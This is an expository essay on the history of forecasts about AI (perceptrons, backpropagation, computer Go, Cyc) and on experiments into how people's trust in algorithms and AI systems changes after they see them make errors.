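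Their proof starts with a long figure in two separate pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends leaves two pieces again. For the original figure, the perceptron's total must fall short of the threshold by some amount d, so redrawing either end alone must add more than d. No unit receives input from both ends, so redrawing both adds more than 2d, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is exclusive-or again, with the two ends as the inputs.

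Larger units helped, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points (with opposite edges joined), some would each have to take input from many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also thought people made too much of Rosenblatt's proof that learning always succeeds in the end. A machine with a finite number of settings could also succeed by trying them all, so the important question was how much faster learning was than trying every setting.

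These results applied to machines with one trainable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for machines with more layers. They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and said that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The judgement was wrong, but Minsky and Papert had presented it as a guess.

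They also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with generally disappointing results. The machines worked well on very simple problems but got much worse as the tasks became harder. Making them larger or running them longer usually did not help much.

### Did the book cause the decline?

People often say that *Perceptrons* halted research on neural networks until the 1980s. Minsky encouraged this view in a 1981 profile, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks through the 1970s, also remembered the book's "dampening effects".

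The dates are a problem for this account. Olazaran interviewed members of the main American groups and found that two of the three had given up by about 1966. Bernard Widrow at Stanford University had repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with two adjustable layers. His rule for training a single unit was working very well in antennas that tuned out interference, so his group moved to antenna work. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for neural networks was running out and the researchers turned to building a robot. One of them, Nils Nilsson, recalled that he had still expected networks to be of some use one day, but thought his group had got about as far as it could.

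Minsky and Papert's criticism could have had some effect before 1969, because much of it was already known by the mid-1960s and Minsky had advised the Stanford Research Institute group. They also had a motive, since Papert (1988) admits in *One AI or Many?* to some hostility and to thinking that people were wasting research money on neural networks. But researchers already knew the main obstacle, which was training networks with several layers. Rosenblatt had included it in a list of fifteen problems he published in 1962.

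Olazaran's explanation is sociological. He points out that the proofs did not require anyone to reject multilayer networks, and argues that rule-based artificial intelligence won because it had stronger allies. He counts as allies both funding agencies such as DARPA (then ARPA) and the digital computer, which was improving quickly and suited rule-based programs better than neural networks. He is right about the proofs, but his own interviews show several capable groups failing at the same technical problem, and they might not have solved it quickly even with friendlier sponsors. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons with limited funds until he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

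The best evidence that the book and the loss of funding did harm is that hardly anyone noticed when Paul Werbos described a suitable training method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. In a busier field, somebody would probably have tried it on perceptrons well before the 1980s. So the book seems to have prolonged a decline that began without it.

### Backpropagation and the second retreat

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the missing training method widely known. Backpropagation replaces each unit's sudden threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error E. It then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, it adjusts every weight in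 the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small step size. This answers the question of which hidden units to change, since every weight gets a correction in proportion to its effect on the error.

One early network learned exclusive-or this way, but needed 2,232 training cycles. Papert asked whether people should be impressed that it had learned at all or by how slowly it had learned. He remarked that people count a short flight as a flight but call a little intelligence stupidity. He thought it more useful to ask which tasks such a network would learn quickly and which slowly. He also thought the claims for the new networks were seriously exaggerated, but his doubts went back to the 1960s, so the slow demonstration can't have caused them.

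By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had a network that read handwritten postal codes, and in the 1990s banks used its successors to read cheques. Networks with many layers still trained badly. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by the slope of the activation function at each layer, and the usual function, the logistic curve, has a slope of at most 1/4. Unless large weights make up for it, the correction after ten layers is at most (1/4)¹⁰ of its original size, or about a millionth, so the early layers learn almost nothing.

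Rival methods often did as well on the small datasets then available, and had better mathematical foundations. Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent one of them, the support vector machine, also worked at Bell Labs. In March 1995 he bet his colleague Larry Jackel a dinner that within ten years nobody in his right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995. Vapnik lost, since banks were still using them. Jackel lost a second bet, that by 2000 people would understand why large networks worked. Vapnik's doubts therefore seem to have come more from the lack of a theory than from poor results. Many others shared his doubts. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

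The change came with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled. In a yearly contest from 2010, programs trained on 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with a neural network that had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was 3.6 percent, while a person who had practised the task had a rate of 5.1 percent.

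The 2012 network had about 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics processors, chips made for video games. It still learned by backpropagation, but most of its units used a curve with a slope of 1 for any positive input, so corrections did not shrink from layer to layer as they had in earlier networks. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected faster processors and more pictures to be enough to improve their results, almost the reverse of what Minsky and Papert had reported in 1969.

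### Why chess methods failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. In July 1997, less than three months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of Go, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

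The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), where Hut made his forecast, attributes the programs' weakness partly to the number of possible moves in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions in chess and 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, in Go. Even after discarding most of the possibilities, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have taken a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go.

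The longer search would not have helped much anyway, because programs had no way to calculate who was winning at the end of it. A chess program can estimate this by counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9, then adding points for their positions. In Go all stones are alike, and a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" and said that a program would have to play smart like a person. His program recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves in a typical turn.

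In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap, and nine is normally a very large one. In August 1998 the program The Many Faces of Go received 29 stones against the strong amateur Martin Müller and lost. *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, which analyses that game, also notes that ordinary tournament games of the time hid much of Go's complexity, so a program could look competent until it faced a harder test.

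### Random games and learned judgement

In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone introduced Monte Carlo tree search, a method that does not need a formula for judging positions. From a given position, the program plays a large number of partly random games to the end, where it is easy to count who has won. The share of games won serves as an estimate of how good the position is. A common version of the method chooses which move to try next by calculating, for each move,

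(wins / n) + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of games tried with that move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose that c is 1, that one move has won 60 games out of 100, and that another has won 5 out of 10. Their values are about 0.82 and 1.19, so the program tries the second move next, because it knows less about it. Bad moves soon get little attention, which reduces the problem of having 200 choices.

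Communications of the ACM reported that the method brought programs close to the best professionals on a small 9 by 9 board. Progress on the full board was slower. An early version of Wikipedia's *Computer Go* ranked the best programs at 1 to 3 kyu, just below the dan grades of expert players. In August 2008 MoGo beat a professional after receiving a nine-stone handicap. By 2012 Zen had beaten a professional with only four stones, and Crazy Stone did the same in 2014.

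Programs next improved by using neural networks to judge moves and positions. In December 2014 researchers at the University of Toronto, Google DeepMind and Google Brain described a network that had learned from the games of strong players. It predicted their moves correctly 55 percent of the time, and without any search it beat an older program, GNU Go, in 97 percent of games. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined such a network with a second one that estimated the chance of winning from any position, trained on millions of positions from games AlphaGo had played against itself. Together with Monte Carlo search, these networks gave AlphaGo what programs had lacked in 1997, a way to ignore most moves and a way to tell who was ahead.

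### The forecasts for Go

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. These are some earlier forecasts of when a program would reach that level:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Programs at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | 100 years or more | Lost to players with a few months' practice |
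| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue | Within 10 years | Just below expert amateurs |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe 10 years | Beat professionals with four extra stones |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | About 10 years at the current rate | The same |

Hsu made the best of these forecasts, but not for the best reasons. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reports that he wanted to apply Deep Blue's approach to Go. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog reply, objected that Monte Carlo search was obviously more promising, and AlphaGo did later use it. Hsu was right to expect computing power to matter, but AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against the chess champion.

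Another forecast from 1997 was much closer than Hut's. Darren Cook, a programmer, bet the amateur player John Tromp $1,000 that a program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. Tromp won that match easily, but the program Zen beat him 3–1 in January 2012. Cook had chosen an intermediate level rather than the world championship, which probably made the date easier to estimate.

Coulom knew the programs as well as anyone and said he did not like making predictions, but his forecast was still wrong by about eight years. He had reason to be cautious, since programs needed a four-stone handicap in both 2012 and 2014. A longer period gives a somewhat better forecast. The handicap fell from nine stones to four between August 2008 and March 2014, or about 0.9 stones a year. At that rate it would have reached zero in late 2018. This is only a rough guide, because the opponents differed and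 beating some professional is easier than beating the best.

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the victory over Fan Hui, also reported that experts had expected such a result to take at least ten more years. Google did not name the experts in that passage and had an obvious interest in making the achievement look surprising, but Coulom's forecast suggests that the claim was fair.

Lee made a different mistake. He underestimated how quickly AlphaGo would improve. After seeing its games against Fan Hui, he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He probably could have beaten the October version, but AlphaGo had five more months to improve before their match.

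### Cyc, where the weakness lasted

Douglas Lenat thought that programs were failing because they lacked common sense. He told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that in about 1983 he had noticed almost every branch of artificial intelligence "hitting the same brick wall". In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as logical statements, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Davis (2016) reports in *Evaluating CYC* that the original plan was to encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles from an encyclopaedia. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, and expected reading to become its main source of knowledge around the mid-1990s.

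Lenat (1995) used Bar-Hillel's example of the box and the pen to show why a computer needed common-sense knowledge, and wrote that statistics about which words occur together would not settle questions like it. That forecast failed, since neural networks trained on large amounts of text later learned to handle many such questions.

Cyc's early results were poor. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt examined it in 1994 and called for more objective measures of its progress. A participant in a 2001 mailing-list discussion, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, called Pratt's report a "black eye" for the project and added that half a million rules had clearly not made Cyc useful for common-sense reasoning. In *CYC* (1997), Copeland reviewed how the project dealt with cause, substance and contradictory beliefs, and found its solutions disappointing.

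Those who concluded from this that Cyc would stay weak were right. When Lenat died in 2023, it held roughly 30 million statements, about sixty times as many as in 1994. It had some commercial uses, but it could never read text well enough to replace the people typing in its rules. A lack of money was not the obvious problem, because the project had continued for almost forty years.

### What a forecaster could have known

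The most useful evidence available beforehand was whether a system improved with more computation or data. Perceptrons in 1969 mostly did not, and single-layer machines did remain weak. By 1998, LeCun and his colleagues had trained a newer network on 15,000, then 30,000, then 60,000 handwritten digits. They found that its errors fell with each increase and concluded that still more data would help. Many researchers were abandoning neural networks at the time, and the ImageNet result was still fourteen years away. But reading digits is a narrow task, and the experiment could not show that the improvement would carry over to photographs.

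Monte Carlo programs for Go also chose better moves when given more time, because they could simulate more games, so a forecaster after 2006 could expect them to improve with faster computers. The Go programs of 1997 depended mostly on what their programmers could write down, as did Cyc. Cyc's owners never published regular scores showing whether another million statements made it more capable, so outsiders had little reason to expect the thirtieth million to achieve what the first had not.

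But this kind of evidence is about a method, and a new method can make it irrelevant. Hut had good reason to think that the Go programs of 1997 would not beat a champion, but he could not know how soon someone would think of a better kind of program, so he would have done better to give a very wide range of dates.

Researchers who can say exactly what is missing may still be far from finding it. Hawkins knew in 1961 that neural networks needed a way to train their inner layers, but the field didn't widely adopt one for another 25 years. Lenat knew that Cyc needed to learn by reading, but it never became good enough at it.

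## Experiments on machine errors and later beliefs, 2015–2026

An experimenter can randomly choose who sees a machine make mistakes and who doesn't. If the two groups later hold different beliefs, the mistakes are probably the cause. The history of calculators, translation programs and Go cannot show what an expert would have predicted if the machine had worked better, because each expert saw only one version of events.

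### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Statistical formulas usually predict better than people, but people often prefer a human forecaster. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that seeing the formulas make mistakes was part of the reason. They suggested that a driver who leaves his usual route and arrives twenty minutes late will forgive himself, but may stop trusting a navigation device that makes the same error. The algorithm aversion they tested is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

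In their first study, 361 people at the Wharton School's laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They read details of real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict how well each student had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. The researchers had also built a statistical model from the same kind of data. Chance put each participant into one of four groups:

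- One group made 15 predictions and learned the true results.
- Another saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the true results.
- Another made 15 predictions and saw the model's as well, with the true results.
- The last group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result.

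The model was more accurate than the people, but participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Four more studies brought the total to 2,367 people. In one, the human alternative was another participant, so the result didn't depend on people's pride in their own forecasts. Two others took place online and used a ranking of the fifty American states instead of students.

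Participants could reasonably lose confidence in the model. Suppose a participant expects the model's forecasts to be within 5 percentiles half the time, and her own a quarter of the time. Over 15 students, the model manages it three times and she manages it twice. The model has fallen further short of her expectations than she has, so she should lower her opinion of it, but it is still the better choice. She would be mistaken to choose by how far each fell short, because her bonus depends on which forecaster is more accurate.

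Dietvorst and colleagues also listed older explanations for algorithm aversion that rested mostly on anecdote. One was that people think human forecasters improve with experience but algorithms cannot learn. If so, people were judging how fast forecasters improve as well as how well they perform, and they were right that a fixed formula would keep making the same kind of error. But an AI system can improve if its makers keep retraining it, and someone who still believes that machines don't learn will treat its present errors as permanent.

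The same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found a way to reduce the aversion in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In three studies, people chose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own. They were willing to use the algorithm if they could, in the subtitle's words, "(even slightly) modify" it. Being allowed to make small adjustments would hardly change anyone's opinion of the algorithm's accuracy, so people were probably reluctant at first partly because they wanted control.

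People can also reject an algorithm they believe in. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) theoretically models workers who combine an algorithm's signal with private information. A skilled worker sometimes has good reason to override the algorithm. A less skilled worker would do better to follow it every time, but that would reveal that he has nothing to add, so he sometimes overrides it to look skilled. No worker in the model has a false belief about the algorithm. The model is not based on an experiment, but it shows why refusing to use a machine is weak evidence of what a person thinks the machine can do.

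Later findings conflict. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes research showing algorithm aversion in medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and other fields, but also research showing algorithm appreciation, in which people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes from a similar review that attitudes depend on context. It adds that people often believe algorithms perform almost perfectly and quickly lose trust in them after an error, and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject.

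*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did not find that kind of difference between groups. Members of the American public rejected correct advice from a decision-support system 45.1 percent of the time, and people at the West Point military academy did so 44.4 percent of the time. But the study counted any failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion. It did not measure whether people trusted the system less after seeing it make a mistake, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2015 result.

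### Errors shown first and errors shown last

The Wharton studies compared people who had seen an algorithm's errors with people who had not. Testing whether early errors damage trust more than later ones requires showing all participants the same errors, early to some and late to others. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) ran such an experiment with pictures of insects and other arthropods.

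Participants reviewed 40 photographs one at a time, each with a label and a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture behind the label. These were presented as the output of an image classifier, but an entomologist on the team had made them all. Of the labels, 19 were right and 21 wrong, an accuracy of 47.5 percent. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first and then all the errors, and the other half saw the errors first. After every five pictures they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7, and at the end they estimated its accuracy and filled in a questionnaire about trust.

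The researchers recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111. Of these, 55 had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the other 56, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about insects.

Among the participants with training, those who saw the errors first reported much lower trust, on average over the eight ratings, than those who saw the correct labels first. They also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy at the end. Order made no significant difference to either measure among the novices, who trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy.

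The average of the eight ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. Even someone who simply kept count would have reported different numbers in the two conditions, because the share of correct labels so far was different at every stage except the last:

| Pictures seen | Correct so far, correct labels first | Correct so far, errors first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
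| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

An unbiased participant who counted perfectly would have given an average rating of about 80 percent in one condition and 17 percent in the other across all eight ratings. The final estimate of accuracy is a better test of bias, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. The trained participants' final estimates still differed depending on the order of the labels. On the final trust questionnaire, though, the effect of order just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

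The participants' comments suggest that early errors kept many of them from trusting the system later. Of the 28 trained people who saw correct labels first, 21 said that their trust had started high and then fallen, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only 8 said that their trust had risen. Another 11 said they had never trusted the system, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the labels were getting better. One noticed that accuracy got "much better towards the end" but could not forgive the early mistakes, which "were too scandalous".

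The errors-first system got the first 21 pictures wrong and the next 19 right, so it was the more promising of the two to someone looking for a trend. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of that order would have been about 1 in 131 billion, so an attentive observer had good reason to think the system had changed and would get the next picture right. Yet the trained participants who saw this improvement rated the system's accuracy lower than those who saw its accuracy collapse. They may have expected it to do better in future, since they were estimating its accuracy rather than forecasting, but their answers look much more like anchoring than extrapolation.

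### Why expertise might make early errors count for more

The simplest explanation for the difference between the groups is that the novices couldn't see the errors. Someone who can't tell a metalmark butterfly from a brown argus won't form a bad first impression of a system that confuses them. Nourani and colleagues accept this, and suggest that novices might behave like the trained group on a task where they could recognise mistakes. If so, the experiment shows that people anchor on errors they notice and that experts notice more of them, but not that expertise makes anyone more prone to anchoring.

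Knowledge of a subject could still affect how people respond to a machine's errors. An expert can tell that confusing two families is a worse error than confusing two similar species. An expert can also explain the error, for example by deciding that the system is looking at colour and ignoring shape, and may then attribute later correct answers to luck. That would resemble the sentencing experiments, in which a high starting number brought arguments for a high sentence to mind. An expert's own judgement is also a good alternative to the machine. A 1986 experiment that Dietvorst and colleagues cite found that people with expertise in a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

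The trained participants knew about insects but not about image classifiers. In most of the historical cases, too, the people who knew the subject were not the ones who knew how the machine could improve. A professional translator in 1966 could find every fault in a page of machine output, but a programmer was better placed to judge which faults a larger dictionary would fix. The experiment is evidence about people like the translator. It does not show whether someone who understands how classifiers improve would have given the errors-first system a better report or made the same mistake.

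### Human projection

An error's timing can affect how much it counts. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people also consider how hard the task was, but use the wrong measure of difficulty. People assume that what is hard or easy for them is also hard or easy for a machine, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection.

Their model starts with how people judge one another. An observer believes that someone's chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. The observer also believes that failing an easy task says more about low ability than failing a hard one, and that succeeding at a hard task says more about high ability than succeeding at an easy one. Some invented numbers show why this works for people:

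| Observation | Chance if able | Chance if weak | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 30% | 15 to 1 for "weak" |
| Fails a hard problem | 60% | 90% | 1.5 to 1 for "weak" |

An observer who starts at even odds that a person is able should lower that estimate to about 6 percent if the person fails the easy problem, and to 40 percent if the person fails the hard one. Nearly all able people solve the easy problem, so failing it is strong evidence that a person is not able.

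Suppose a machine's successes are unrelated to what people find difficult, and a good machine fails 20 percent of all problems while a poor one fails 60 percent. A poor machine is then three times as likely as a good one to fail any given problem. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the machine is good is 25 percent after one failure, whichever problem it failed. An observer who assumes that problems hard for people are also hard for the machine will estimate 6 percent after a failure on the easy problem, which is far too low, and 40 percent after a failure on the hard one, which is too high.

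This error differs from anchoring because people who project may combine the evidence correctly but use a likelihood ratio suited to humans rather than machines. They will react most strongly to the failures that look most ridiculous, which other people are also likely to pass on. ChatGPT's miscount of the letter r in "strawberry", which Dreyfuss and Raux mention, became famous because a child could have counted correctly.

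To test the model, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each one was by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, against 67 percent for people. It did worse than people on the problems they found easy, and its accuracy did not correlate with how hard the problems were for people.

One group of 222 participants then predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. Each participant first estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT would solve one problem, then learned whether they had solved a different problem and revised the estimate. Participants earned money for accurate predictions.

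Before seeing any results, participants expected both people and ChatGPT to succeed less often on problems that people find harder, with a slope of −0.65 for people and −0.32 for ChatGPT. The correct slope for ChatGPT was close to zero, so participants made only about half the adjustment they should have. As the model predicts, they then lowered their expectations more sharply when ChatGPT failed on an easy problem and raised them more sharply when it succeeded on a hard one.

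Dreyfuss and Raux don't regard this projection as simply a bias. Someone who knows nothing about how a program works needs a starting point, and people are the most familiar example of something that does mathematics. Projection is also harmless wherever the same things are difficult for machines and people. The researchers present the ChatGPT 3.5 results as an example of a mismatch, not a description of newer models.

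### Choosing between people and a machine

A further experiment gave participants experience that could be expected to correct the error. They made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People succeeded on 78 percent of "blue" problems and 23 percent of "green" problems, while the AI succeeded on 66 percent of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green problems to the AI.

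The researchers presented the AI in two ways. For 59 participants, it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the other 58, it was an anonymous black box. At the end, 34 percent of the chatbot group chose the AI for both colours, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group. In the chatbot group, 55 percent chose the best policy, compared with 73 percent in the black-box group. Making the AI seem less like a person seems to have helped participants notice that its strengths differed from a person's, but with fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

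A field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misinterprets a question and answers a different one. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could easily make the first mistake and would be very unlikely to make the second.

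Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real chatbot conversations in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one much more reasonable. They showed 451 current or expecting parents the reasonable mistakes and 454 the unreasonable ones. Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80 percent further in the second group, and trust fell 75 percent further. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, and 49 percent of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of the second.

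Use of Dewey afterwards also differed, at 3.3 percent against 1.3 percent. That is about 15 people compared with 6, so a few people could have changed the result. The evidence for a difference in beliefs is much stronger. The strange mistakes were a poor guide to Dewey's answers, which were mostly very useful. The parents' reaction is still somewhat defensible, because they had seen only failures, and an answer from the wrong subject might suggest that the system could say anything.

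### Late adoption followed by too much

A projecting observer believes that whoever is better at one task has more ability and must therefore be better at the others. Dreyfuss and Raux show that this belief leads a firm to use the machine for everything or for nothing. In an appendix, they let the technology improve over time. A projecting firm then adopts the machine later than a rational firm would, and once it adopts, it uses the machine even for tasks that people still do better.

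A simplified example, using the human success rates from the delegation experiment, shows how one mistake can make a firm use a machine too little at first and too much later. People succeed at 78 percent of easy tasks and 23 percent of hard ones. Suppose a machine succeeds equally often at both and improves every year. A rational firm gives it the hard tasks once it passes 23 percent and the easy ones once it passes 78 percent. A projecting firm expects either people or the machine to be better at both kinds of task, so suppose it compares the machine's success rate with the human average of 50.5 percent. The firm then wrongly leaves the machine unused while its success rate is between 23 and 50.5 percent, and wrongly gives it the easy tasks as well as the hard ones while the rate is between 50.5 and 78 percent.

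In the first stage, which is the more interesting one for studying forecasts, the machine is already better than people at something, but its failures at easy tasks hide this. An observer at this stage will be too pessimistic about what the machine can do now, and then surprised by how suddenly it seems to become useful. In the second stage, the observer finally changes his mind but becomes too optimistic, so correcting pessimism does not always improve a forecast. This part of the argument is theoretical, however, and the delegation experiment tested it only with a machine that stayed the same.

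### What people infer from one answer

The experiments with mathematics problems and insect pictures each concerned a single kind of task. A language model handles thousands, so a failure on one could also lower expectations on unrelated tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how far people generalise in this way. Participants judged how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

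In most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy did not affect expectations about arithmetic. So a single failure does not usually lower a person's whole opinion of a model, and the researchers had to select related pairs to find enough changes to study.

They then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. Across 10,000 random pairs, it predicted that a wrong answer changes beliefs with probability 0.46 and a right answer with probability 0.32. These figures are model predictions, not counts of what participants did. The difference is consistent with people being harsher on machine errors, but it would also appear among unbiased people who expected mostly right answers, since a surprise ought to change beliefs more than a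 confirmation.

In one of their examples, which closely matches human projection, people hardly change their expectations for a complex chemistry question if a model answers a simple question about colour correctly, but are more likely to change them if it answers incorrectly. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article on the research, adds that participants were good at predicting how a person would do on a related question and much worse at predicting how a language model would do.

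Generalising badly can also make people too confident. The researchers imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve an advanced calculus problem will trust it with elementary ones, and so may get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight models with what people would expect after seeing one answer. GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569, if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It came last if users required 99 percent confidence. But the scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and were based on 500 sampled pairs, so the ranking is less certain than the general point.

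### Slow updating and carry-over between tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people underreacted to each error an AI made, whereas they would be expected to overreact if a few errors were enough to make them lose faith in machines. In the experiment, 240 people worked with what appeared to be one AI assistant on three tasks of ten items each. The researchers had fixed its accuracy in advance at 30 percent for finding grammatical errors, 60 percent for planning trips and 90 percent for answering questions about pictures. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct solution and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

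The experimenters compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires, which in this setting is

change = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief a Bayesian would hold before that item, t is the number of items seen, and n₀ measures how firmly the person held the original belief. To find each person's n₀, the researchers asked participants beforehand what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 60 percent with an n₀ of 9 should drop by 60 / 10 = 6 percentage points after a first failure.

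Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula requires, so the person in the example would drop by about 3 points. They under-updated after successes as well as failures, the same conservatism that psychologists found in experiments with urns and coloured balls. The estimate uses only the updates where the answers about n₀ made sense, fewer than half of the total, but looser rules for including data gave nearly the same figure.

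Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next (about 4 in a simpler analysis). Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of beliefs between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because the assistant was apparently the same each time, and a system that does badly at one job is somewhat more likely to be bad overall. But the tasks varied as much in difficulty for the AI as in subject, so the carried-over belief was often a poor guide.

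Slow updating would prolong the effect of a poor first demonstration. Someone who begins with a low opinion of a system that works well, and changes it only half as much as the evidence warrants, will stay too pessimistic for a long time. An initially high opinion of a poor system will likewise stay too high. The experiment could not compare the effects of early and late errors because the researchers placed the errors at random within each task. They also cite an experiment in which people gave most weight to the latest outcome, the reverse of what the trained insect-watchers did.

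It is not obvious how to reconcile slow updating with algorithm aversion. Belief and choice may respond differently, so that a small loss of confidence could change a decision between two close alternatives. The 2026 study is consistent with this, since people were more willing to leave an item to the AI when they rated its accuracy highly and less willing when they felt confident themselves. It is also possible that people in 2015 began with inflated expectations of the statistical model, so their confidence had further to fall.

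### Expecting too much

There is good evidence that people have inflated expectations of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Among the third who never learned any true scores, those who judged an AI put it an average of 3.0 points above themselves, while those who judged another person put that person only 0.8 points above themselves.

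The other participants saw the true scores after every set, and the researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar results. Estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. But after 16 sets, participants still rated a strong AI player about 0.6 points higher than an equally good person. A machine's good early reputation can therefore persist despite contrary evidence, as a bad one can.

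Even a warning may not lower expectations much. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told volunteers that an AI would adjust the pace of a task in which they had to recognise letters flashed on a screen, but no AI was used. Some participants read that the system was reliable and improved performance. Others read that it was risky and untested and had made earlier users perform worse. In the analysis of 64 people, both groups thought they did better with the AI switched on, and the researchers found no clear difference between the groups. On average, participants expected or remembered about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it.

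Perhaps some participants had skimmed the warning. In a second study, online, 90 people read only the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who had to answer questions expected hardly any more correct answers with the AI than without it, though they still expected to be faster. The others expected about 20 more correct answers with it. So a warning has some effect when people have to take it in. Both studies measured what people expected of their own performance with a sham assistant, and both used descriptions of failure. Failures that people see for themselves may be more persuasive.

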